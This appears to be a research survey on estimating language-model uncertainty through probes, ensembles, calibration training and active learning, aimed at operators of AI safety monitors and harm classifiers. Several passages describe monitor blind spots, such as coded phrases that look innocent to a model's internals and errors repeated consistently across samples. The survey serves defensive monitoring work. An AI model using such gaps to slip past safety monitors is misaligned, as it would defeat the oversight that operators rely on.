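Calibration figures depend most on the dataset. When GPT-5-mini answered questions about a supplied text and stated its confidence once, it was right 96% of the time and its ECE was 0.01, but its AUROC was only 0.68. A model that always stated 96% would also have had an ECE near zero on these questions. Combining five samples raised the ECE to 0.11, because when accuracy is this high, one differing answer in five can pull the confidence too low. On questions that require combining several facts, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 26% of the time. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.64,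 and sampling cut that to 0.32.

Traffic through a safety monitor is more like the easy dataset, since most requests are harmless and most verdicts are right. A low ECE on such traffic is weak evidence that a method can pick out the few wrong verdicts. To test that, an operator needs labelled examples of the monitor's mistakes, including harmful requests it passed with full confidence.

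## Experiments on reading uncertainty from model internals, from several models and after special training

An operator who hosts a model can look for signs of error beyond its text by reading its internal activations or comparing the outputs of several versions of it. They can also train the model further so that its stated confidence becomes more accurate.

### Training a probe to predict a model's errors

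A language model processes text in a series of layers, and after each layer every token has its own vector of up to several thousand numbers, called its hidden state. A probe for the model's own errors is usually a linear classifier that reads one of these vectors. (Probes for harmful content often have the same form but train on other labels.) Building one takes four steps:

1. Have the model answer a few thousand questions, and label each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
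2. Save a hidden state for each question. The one at the last token of the question allows a prediction before the model writes anything, while the one at the end of the answer also reflects what the model wrote. For long texts, some probes pool the hidden states of many tokens, for example by averaging them.
3. Fit a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $c=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$ predicts the labels with the lowest cross-entropy, also called logistic loss. Here $h$ is the hidden state and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
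4. Repeat this for several layers and keep the one with the highest AUROC on questions outside the training set.

Because this loss is a proper scoring rule, $c$ estimates the probability that the answer is right. At inference, the probe adds one weighted sum to the model's normal computation, whereas semantic entropy usually requires generating five to ten extra answers.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested which layers and how much data a probe needs, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probe, which is simpler than logistic regression, scores a question by how far the model's hidden state lies along the line from the average state for wrong answers to the average for right ones. AUROC was low in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. The probe worked well with as few as 160 labelled questions,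 and 2,560 were enough to match the result from all 48,540.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which made the target about 0.67. They fine-tuned the whole model along with a new output for this prediction, so their method takes much more computation than training a probe on a frozen model.

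With a 52-billion-parameter model, the predictor trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic. It reached only 0.62 on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage. Training on four kinds of task instead of one, still without GSM8K, raised the AUROC on GSM8K to 0.75.

### Probes on unfamiliar subjects

Labelling answers as right or wrong requires an answer key. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoided the need for one by training probes to predict semantic entropy. They sampled ten answers per question, computed the semantic entropy, and labelled it "high" or "low" using the cut-off that made the values within each group most uniform. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict these labels from the model's hidden states. An operator could do the same with unlabelled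 requests from its own logs.

On the kinds of question they had trained on, semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. On unseen tasks they did better, by 2 to 11 AUROC points on average, depending on the model. They did worse than methods that generate ten extra answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a correctness probe may learn to recognise subjects on which the model does well, which is of little use on other subjects. In one test, adding a passage that contained the answer raised a model's accuracy from 26% to 78%. The semantic entropy probe's predicted uncertainty fell, although it had never trained on questions with passages. But semantic entropy is low when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, so a probe trained to predict it misses those errors too.

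Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested transfer more widely. They trained their probe on trivia questions and compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier whose only input is a numerical representation of the question from a different model. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Classifier on the question alone | Stated confidence |
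|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (as in training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The classifier did best on trivia, where it could learn which topics the models often got wrong, but it lost most of its advantage elsewhere. This is good evidence that hidden states carry information about the model and not just about the question. On GSM8K, all three methods were close to chance. When a problem takes several steps of reasoning, the state at the end of the question may contain little information about whether those steps will be correct.

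Transfer also varies between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome. A probe on a Llama model beat the baseline by 18.9 percentage points on the dataset it was trained on and by 15.2 on others. Probes on a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than the baseline on average when transferred to other datasets. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, improved error detection by reading the hidden states of the tokens that contain the answer, such as "1932" in a sentence about when a bridge opened. They also found that probes generalise only between tasks that require the same skill. A probe that predicts a monitor's errors on questions about weapons may therefore carry no information about its errors on fraud.

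Any such probe may be unable to detect some errors. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. They found that one kind of hallucination has hidden states that form separate clusters, while another has hidden states that largely overlap with those of factual answers, so standard detectors fail on it.

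### Whether a probe adds to output confidence

A model computes its token probabilities from its hidden states, so a probe on those states might only repeat what the probabilities already show. Several comparisons from 2026 suggest that this is often the case. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), output confidence detected errors better than a probe in six of seven models with more than 410 million parameters. The gap in AUROC was 0.087 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.157 for a Pythia model of similar size. For code, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports 0.842 for the probe and 0.838 for token entropy in one model. In another model, the probe scored 0.677 and output confidence scored 0.703.

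Whether probes or output-based scores perform better can depend on the metric. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared the two before and after Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, $A$ and $B$, so that $\sigma(As+B)$ turns a raw score $s$ into a calibrated probability. Before scaling, the probes did at least as well as the output-based scores. After scaling, the output-based scores generally had lower expected calibration error (ECE), but a linear probe still had the best Brier score. An operator who has token probabilities should therefore rescale and test them before building a probe.

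Before a model writes an answer, there are no token probabilities for it, so a probe has a clear advantage at that stage. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted whether a program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 from prompt length. Prompt length is a weak baseline, though, because a probe can also beat it by detecting which problems are hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) included question difficulty in the baseline and found that, early in the reasoning, hidden states added little across questions but still helped to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Detecting hard requests may be enough for escalation, but choosing between two verdicts on one request requires a signal that separates right from wrong answers to that request.

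*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that probes added information beyond the text in long reasoning. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.77 to 0.78 for a baseline that used text features, and combining the two improved on the baseline. The probe missed failures due to gaps in the model's capability more often than it missed near misses. A stronger model could probably fix many of those capability failures, so a cascade should escalate them.

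### Models whose errors are harder to read

How much a probe can add to output confidence depends on the model's architecture and training. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to identify which tokens a model would predict badly, then removed the part of the signal explained by output confidence and the magnitude of the activation vector. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed 60% of the signal on average. In the small model GPT-2, the rank correlation between probe score and prediction error fell from 0.51 to 0.29.

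The most controlled evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models trained on nearly the same data with the same general recipe. In six configurations, the remaining correlation was between 0.21 and 0.38. In three training runs of models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (units that let a layer draw on other tokens), it was about 0.10, even though one of these models had 3.5 times as many parameters as another. Neither reading other layers nor using a nonlinear probe recovered the signal. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model with this configuration, the correlation fell from 0.30 after 256 training steps to 0.11 by the end of training, while the model's predictions of text kept improving. A 1-billion-parameter model with another configuration finished at 0.25.

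Architecture can't fully explain the differences, because Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same hidden width, yet their correlations were 0.31 and 0.09. Within Pythia, the only configuration with 24 layers is also the only one with 16 heads, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Probes may still be useful on a model with a low correlation, since correctness probes transferred well in some Llama models. Those probes predict whether a whole answer is right, while Carmichael measured errors in predicting the next token after removing confidence.

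The practical gain was small even where the signal remained. When the probe and output confidence each flagged 20% of GPT-2's tokens, 14.9% of all errors were ones that only the probe caught. Random flagging in place of the probe would have caught 13.0%. On question-answering tasks, only the probe caught about one error in eight, but without a random baseline it is hard to judge how much the probe helped. On fluent falsehoods, the probe was close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57.

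### Uncertainty from several models

Active learning committees need predictions from several plausible models. Bayesian methods formalise this with a probability distribution over the network's weights, called the posterior, instead of a single best setting. In practice, they draw several settings from the posterior to form the committee, then average the predictions and measure how much they disagree. The methods differ in how they obtain the settings.

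A **deep ensemble** is a group of networks with the same architecture, each trained from different random starting weights and usually with the data in a different order. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, so an ensemble of five needs 70 gigabytes and five times the computation per request. Few developers could afford to pretrain a large language model five times, so the members usually start from one pretrained model and differ only in later training. They therefore share any gaps left by pretraining.

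**Monte Carlo dropout** needs only one set of weights. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step. If the operator leaves dropout on after training and runs the same request ten times, each run uses a slightly different network. This needs no extra memory, but it takes ten passes through the model. The network must also have been trained with dropout, and many large language models were not.

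A **Laplace approximation** starts from the trained weights and estimates how far each could move before the fit to the data gets noticeably worse. With a single weight $\theta$ and trained value $\hat\theta$, if the loss near its minimum rises as $\tfrac12 k(\theta-\hat\theta)^2$, the approximate posterior is a normal distribution around $\hat\theta$ with variance $1/k$. A curvature $k$ of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 1 gives 1. With many weights, $k$ becomes a matrix with an entry for every pair. For 7 billion weights, it would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries and take up roughly 100 million terabytes. Practical versions keep only the diagonal or small blocks, or cover only the last layer.

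**Low-rank adapters** let an operator estimate uncertainty over far fewer parameters than the full model has. An adapter leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the weight matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 parameters, 0.4% of the original 16.8 million. The operator can train several adapters or apply a Laplace approximation to one. Either method captures uncertainty about the fine-tuning but not about what the model learned in pretraining.

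An **epistemic neural network** takes a random index $z$ as a second input, and each value of $z$ stands for one hypothesis about the right answer. An ensemble is the special case in which $z$ picks a member. An epinet is a version that needs less compute. It is a small network that takes the large model's hidden state and $z$ as inputs and adds a correction to the large model's output. Part of the epinet keeps its random starting values, so its outputs vary with $z$ until training data make them converge. Using the same values of $z$ for two requests also shows whether their uncertainty has a common source, which helps avoid near-copies in a batch of examples to label. But if a coded phrase produces nearly the same hidden state as an innocent one, the epinet's uncertainty estimates for the two will be nearly the same.

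| Method | What varies | Memory | Computation per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | All trained weights | Five models | Five passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are off | One model | Ten or so passes |
| Laplace approximation | Weights near the trained ones | One model plus curvature | Several passes, or one if only the last layer varies |
| Several adapters | The added matrices | One model plus about 1% per adapter | One pass per adapter |
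| Epinet | The random index | One model plus a small network | One large pass and many small ones |

#### The case for Bayesian methods and the reply

Supporters of Bayesian methods argue that ordinary training throws away information by keeping one setting of the weights when many fit the data. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) lists better uncertainty estimates, better generalisation and more robustness to adversarial attacks among the benefits. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that many people see the approach as a route to trustworthy AI. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) offers an argument from principle, that Bayesian probability provided the rules for learning optimally from data long before deep learning.

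According to the 2024 thesis, Bayesian inference, unlike ordinary training, does not scale to modern networks and datasets. The thesis adds that an informative prior (the distribution over weights before any data) is hard to choose because nobody can interpret the effect of a single weight. Even an exact posterior would depend on that choice.

Sceptics reply that signals from a single model work as well with fewer resources. Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models give calibrated answers supports this view, as do probes that work with a few thousand labels. Young's simulations also count against small ensembles, because the members converged on the same prediction even though they all lacked the same information. But most tests of single-model signals measure how well they detect wrong answers, not whether they identify the cause, and an operator buying labels needs to tell ambiguous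 requests from unfamiliar ones. A fair comparison would give every method the same compute budget. Five adapters would have to beat both five samples from one model and one pass through a model about five times as large.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a reasoning model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess pays as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

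$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[R]&=p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]\\&=p^2-(q-p)^2.\end{aligned}$$

The last term disappears when $q=p$, so the expected reward is highest when the model states its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the expected reward is 0.49 for stating 70% and 0.40 for stating 100%. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

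Both parts of the reward are necessary. If only calibration counted, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would lose nothing, while an answer with an honest 70% confidence would lose 0.21 on average. The logarithmic score causes a similar problem even when the model also gets a point for being right, because its penalties have no upper limit. An answer with an honest 50% confidence would then earn $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

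Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to create uncertainty about the answers. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Unseen AUROC | Unseen ECE |
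|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same model, answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Same model, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Same model, separate 7-billion-parameter classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
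| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness had an ECE of 0.37 and was wrong 37% of the time, as if it stated 100% confidence for every answer. The calibration reward fixed this miscalibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The Brier score was less impressive, at 0.21, since always stating 62% confidence would have given 0.24. Answer-token probabilities ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better than the calibration-trained model did, so an operator working only on familiar questions could rescale those probabilities instead. On unseen datasets, the calibration-trained model ranked answers best, but its ECE of 0.21 is still too high for fixed thresholds. The comparison may understate how well probes work, because the probe tested read only the final layer, and middle layers often work better.

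Part of the gain came from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it stated a number. Leaving out the analysis cut the average response on HotpotQA from 249 tokens to 113 and raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model for such an analysis, without the new reward, lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Training on mathematics reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on unseen datasets. A variant that first imitated uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model had an ECE of 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on unseen datasets. But its accuracy on the unseen datasets was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues also found that on unseen questions, the model's confidence in answers that contradict each other could add up to more than 100%.

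#### Learning from the spread of sampled answers

Whether one answer is right is a coarse training signal, since a model with a 70% chance of success sees only a 1 or a 0. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replaced it with a graded target, in three stages:

1. **Entropy.** The model answers each question several times, and another model turns the answers into vectors. The method computes an entropy from the similarities between them. If answers with the same meaning had a similarity of 1 and all others 0, the result would equal semantic entropy. With real vectors, partly similar answers count as partly agreeing.
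2. **Platt scaling.** On held-out questions with known answers, the method fits the function that turns this entropy into a probability of error, $u_{\text{cal}}$.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model sees a question and an answer it gave earlier, reasons about its uncertainty and states a probability of error $u$. Its reward is $1-\max(0.05,|u-u_{\text{cal}}|)$.

Because the target is a probability, the model minimizes its absolute error by matching the target to within 0.05. Absolute error would not be a proper scoring rule if the target were a yes-or-no outcome. Training keeps the answers fixed and updates only an adapter, which the operator can leave off until the model has answered, so answer quality doesn't suffer. The method also needs only a single response instead of repeated sampling.

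Jenane and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on two sets of factual questions, with GSM8K as the unseen task.

| Method | ECE, factual questions | AUROC, factual questions | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training, with reasoning | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Brier reward on right or wrong | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Entropy-based reward | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

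The two rewards produced almost equal rankings, so the entropy target improved the scale of the confidence scores but not the model's ability to spot its errors. An ECE of 0.03 on an unseen task is remarkably low, but it comes from one small model and one dataset, and the AUROC of 0.67 is modest. The Brier reward in this test scored only the model's confidence in answers fixed in advance, so the result does not show that the method beats the combined reward of Damani and colleagues.

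The training target depends only on how much the sampled answers vary, so the method, like semantic entropy, misses errors that the model repeats across samples. Platt scaling assigns every unanimous verdict the same average error rate, and a monitor would learn to output that low rate even for errors it always makes.

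## Experiments on active learning for reward models and safety classifiers

Experimenters measure how many labels active learning saves by training one model on examples chosen by an acquisition rule and another on the same number of randomly chosen examples. Random selection is a strong baseline because it needs no computation and gives a representative sample.

Most of the relevant experiments train reward models. The annotator usually sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. If the reward model gives them rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, its predicted probability that the annotator picks A is $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If A's reward is one point higher than B's, this probability is about 73%.

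### A negative result from 2022

At five minutes per comparison, 100,000 comparisons would take one person four years. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether an ensemble could reduce the number of comparisons needed. They started every member from the same pretrained 417-million-parameter language model, gave it a new final layer with random weights, and fine-tuned the whole network on a random half of the labelled data.

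The pool held 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, all with existing human labels. At each step the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of one, until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving tried three rules:

- **Uncertainty sampling** took the comparison with a predicted preference closest to 50–50.
- **Thompson sampling** picked a member at random and took the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward.
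- **Ensemble variance** took the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities differed most.

Over five random seeds, none of the rules gave significantly better accuracy than random choice. However, the experiment had little room to show a gain. Even with the full training set, a model of this size agreed with the annotators on only 61.8% (± 3 points) of test comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

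Gleave and Irving then checked whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault. They replaced the annotators with an "oracle", a reward model trained on all the human labels, and drew new labels from its predicted probabilities. Because they knew these probabilities exactly, they could measure the ensemble's error on each comparison. The rank correlation between this error and the disagreement among ensemble members was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, or about 13% of the variance. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so the problem was its estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

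They explain this result by saying that ensemble members fine-tuned from the same base model are too similar to disagree where they should. They also warn that using a fixed pool may understate the value of active learning, because newly generated pairs of summaries could be more informative than any in the dataset. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that a similar variance-based selection rule saved labels in about three quarters of the robotics and Atari tasks they tried.

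### Later experiments with a fixed pool

A process reward model judges each step of a solution, so its labels take more work than a choice between two summaries. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, halved the number of labels used to train one for mathematics. They put many small output heads on one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and kept the heads different from one another by penalising each for moving far from its random starting weights. A stronger language model labelled a solution only if, at some step up to the first predicted error, the heads' average confidence was below 95% or their outputs had a standard deviation above 0.005.

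With a pool of 100,000 solutions, training on half of the labels, selected by the method, matched the F1 score from training on all of them (0.673). Training on the same number of randomly selected labels gave a score 3.3 points lower. Duan and colleagues chose the method's two thresholds from a grid of twelve settings based on results on the test benchmark, which makes the method look slightly better than it is, but most of the other settings also beat random selection.

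Their larger experiment is better controlled. The rule discarded 47% of more than a million new solutions as too easy. They trained one model on 256,000 random examples from the solutions it kept and another on 256,000 from the whole collection, with labels from the same source. The model trained on the kept examples was consistently better. Since the rule keeps about half of the pool, it saves labels mostly by skipping easy cases rather than by finding a few highly informative ones.

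Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, worked on a better uncertainty estimator for much smaller reward models, mostly for simulated robots. A brief initial training run shows which directions in weight space matter most, and their method tracks uncertainty in only 200 of them. After each label, a Kalman filter (a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements) adjusts the mean and a 200 by 200 covariance matrix. The method can then draw any number of plausible reward models without training each one.

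With 60 comparisons per task, Zhou and Biyik's method predicted held-out preferences at least as well as an ensemble, dropout and two other Bayesian methods, and trained about five times as fast as the ensemble. It also did well when comparisons were chosen at random, so part of its advantage came from how it learns rather than which comparisons it selects. Among the acquisition rules, which included disagreement and entropy, only expected information gain matched or beat random selection for all five methods. Zhou and Biyik do not report what percentage of labels their method saved, and they say it is unclear whether it would work for reward models the size of a large language model.

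### Choosing among newly generated responses

When a pipeline generates several responses to each prompt, the algorithm can choose which two the annotator compares. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt and estimated the quality of every answer with an ensemble of small heads on a frozen language model. A language model acted as the annotator. The team used the resulting data to train a new reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a chatbot directly on the preferences. The table shows the gains in benchmark score over the starting model for six of the nine selection rules.

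| Rule for choosing the two responses | Gain, fine-tuned chatbot | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Widest uncertainty about which is better | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two likely best responses | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| A likely best and a likely worst response | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| One fixed small model against one fixed large model, no annotator | 0.137 | 0.100 |

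Melikidze and colleagues estimate from run-to-run noise that differences below 0.008 for the chatbot and 0.02 for the reward model are not significant. By that standard, choosing the pairs with the widest uncertainty was worse than random choice for the chatbot and no better for the reward model. The two rules that selected for a large gap in quality beat random choice on both. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs improved the chatbot more than 60,000 random pairs did. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, where about 40,000 pairs matched the full dataset without active selection, and random choice was competitive.

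The rule in the last row uses no uncertainty estimates and just assumes that the large model's answer is better, yet it produced the best chatbot. This raises doubts about how much of the chatbot's gain came from uncertainty estimates. The same data produced a poor reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity. A safety judge is much more like a reward model than a chatbot, so the right-hand column is the better guide for a monitoring team.

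Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report a much larger gain in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They updated a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and its reward model together after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the current model wrote 16 responses, giving 120 possible pairs. An epistemic neural network with 100 ensemble members produced 100 estimates, for each pair, of the probability that one response would be preferred to the other, and the algorithm chose the pair whose estimates had the highest variance. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, it chose to compare "positive" with "Neutral". Comparing the lowest-variance pair, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", would have taught the model almost nothing.

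With fewer than 20,000 labels, the uncertainty-guided version matched ordinary training on 200,000. But ordinary training collected all its comparisons from the starting model, so the tenfold reduction in labels combines the effects of continuous updating and of uncertainty. A fairer comparison is with a version that also updated continuously but chose two of the 16 responses at random. That version also did much better than ordinary training, and the uncertainty-guided version did better still. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels by extrapolating fitted curves well beyond their data. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the annotator and also scored the final models.

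Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no such benefit. They also generated fresh responses from the model in training, but updated it directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model. Their rule chose prompts on which the model's responses had high entropy, then the response pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. Across harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following tasks, this rule had little or no consistent advantage over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

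Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When the model was trained for harmlessness with one of the judges, random selection lowered its score on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the average change was close to zero. The differences were much smaller for the two stronger models in that test.

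### What might explain the different results

The experiments differ in several ways at once, which limits how far anyone can attribute their results to a single cause.

| Experiment | Source of uncertainty | Candidates | Labels from | Labels saved relative to random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Fully fine-tuned ensemble | Fixed pool | People | None |
| Duan and colleagues | Heads on a shared model | Fixed pool | Language model | About half |
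| Zhou and Biyik | Kalman filter over 200 directions | Fixed pool | Simulation | Some, no percentage given |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Heads on a frozen model | 30 responses per prompt | Language model | About a third for reward models with the best rules, none with pure uncertainty |
| Asghari and colleagues | Heads on a shared model | 16 fresh responses per prompt | Simulation | Some, part of a tenfold saving over ordinary training |
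| Oh and colleagues | Entropy of a single model | Fresh responses | AI judges | None |

A shared base model cannot fully explain Gleave and Irving's negative result. In the two successful language-model experiments, by Duan and colleagues and by Asghari and colleagues, the heads share nearly the entire network, yet their disagreement was useful. To keep the heads different, Duan and colleagues used a penalty, and Asghari and colleagues added a fixed random network to each head. Ensemble size also matters. Duan and colleagues' results improved up to about 32 heads, and Gleave and Irving's correlation rose with the size of the ensemble. Oh and colleagues used entropy, which is a poorer signal because it also rises with varied wording and longer answers.

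How a rule combines the heads' outputs may matter as much as the heads themselves. Suppose three heads give response A rewards of 1, 3 and 5 and response B rewards of 0, 2 and 4. Every head scores A one point higher, so each gives A a 0.73 probability of winning. The variance of that probability is zero, so Asghari and colleagues' rule would skip the pair. The uncertainty rule in *ActiveUltraFeedback* computes a range for each response separately. Within one standard deviation of the mean, A lies between 1 and 5 and B between 0 and 4. The probability that A wins could then be anything from 0.05 to 0.99, so the pair looks highly informative. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, warns that training on comparisons leaves the overall level of the rewards undetermined, which can inflate the spread between heads. This may be one reason why selecting pairs by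 uncertainty alone failed in one experiment and worked in the other, although nobody has tested it directly.

Duan and colleagues halved the number of labels they needed by selecting from a fixed pool, so active learning can save labels without generating new responses. Generating them doesn't guarantee savings either, since Oh and colleagues did so and saved no labels. New responses can still help, because sampling 16 per prompt gives the algorithm 120 pairs to choose from. None of these experiments ran the same estimator and selection rule on both kinds of data, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

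**Label noise.** Gleave and Irving found that the ambiguity of their comparisons varied widely and was often large enough to mask epistemic uncertainty. The correctness of a step in a mathematical solution is much less ambiguous. All the savings measured in the experiments above came with labels from a model or simulation, which has one consistent set of preferences. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd of people with differing preferences, none of their five methods predicted the labels well. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from training a reward head on a frozen Gemma 2 model with Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. Over 50 seeds, its method picked better responses than two other selection rules did, although the judges were two AI reward models. Clean labels are not enough on their own, as the earlier failure with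 AI judges shows.

**Batch size.** Large batches waste labels on near-duplicates, but this probably didn't cause the 2022 failure, because each label came from a separate random draw of 16 comparisons. The later experiments updated their models after every batch of one to a few dozen labels. None of their reported tests varied only the batch size.

*RewardUQ* compared ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, dropout and a Laplace approximation as ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, but did not use them to choose which examples to label. It scored methods higher for being confidently right and lower for being confidently wrong. No method was best in every comparison, and the size and prior training of the starting model affected the results most. Methods that kept the starting model frozen did much better when it had already been trained to judge responses than when it was a general-purpose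 model.

Starting from a better model can also reduce the gains from active learning. The specialised models in that comparison had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs, far more than any of these experiments tried to save. Oh and colleagues similarly suggest that strong pretrained models need so little steering that a random sample is good enough. A team that starts from a strong judge may therefore get more trustworthy uncertainty estimates but save fewer labels by using them.

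Of the possible causes, the choice of selection rule has the clearest evidence, because Melikidze and colleagues changed the rule while keeping the estimator, prompts and annotator the same. A team can run a similar test on its own data by giving a tenth of its labelling budget to each candidate rule and a tenth to random selection before committing the rest.

### When harmful examples are rare

Active learning has more room to improve on random sampling for harm classifiers than for reward models. Every comparison label gives a reward model an example of a better and a worse response. For a harm classifier, only one request in a hundred may be harmful, so a thousand randomly chosen requests would include only about ten harmful examples.

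The acquisition rule requires an initial classifier, which must be trained on some harmful examples. If 1.34% of comments are harmful, it takes about 3,700 random labels to find 50 of them. Experiments often skip this step. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which studies hate speech in TikTok comments, begins active learning with 30 comments balanced between the classes. In practice, teams search for harmful examples by keyword, which finds only some kinds. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) gives the example of news about contraception, where searching for "birth control" mostly returns coverage from a Catholic perspective.

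They tested whether active learning can recover from such a start. In a collection of social media comments, 1.34% were hate speech against a religious group. The starting set had 50 of these, all directed at Muslims, and 50 other comments. They then used each rule to choose ten batches of 100 comments to label, and trained a small language model on the labelled comments. They also built an easier task from news articles. In this task, 1% of the articles were about world affairs or sport, and the starting examples covered only world affairs. The table gives averages over 25 runs.

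| Rule | F1, news | F1, hate speech | Recall, hate against Muslims | Recall, hate against other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| BALD (with dropout) | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Coverage of the pool | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Discriminative active learning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

On the news task, uncertainty sampling was far better than random choice and easily found articles about sport. It did much worse on hate speech, where it caught only 2% of the hate directed at groups missing from the starting set. Silcock and Löwe attribute this to the classifier confidently scoring such material as harmless, so that uncertainty sampling seldom selected it. BALD failed for the same reason. Sport was probably easier because the classifier could learn the whole topic from a few labelled articles.

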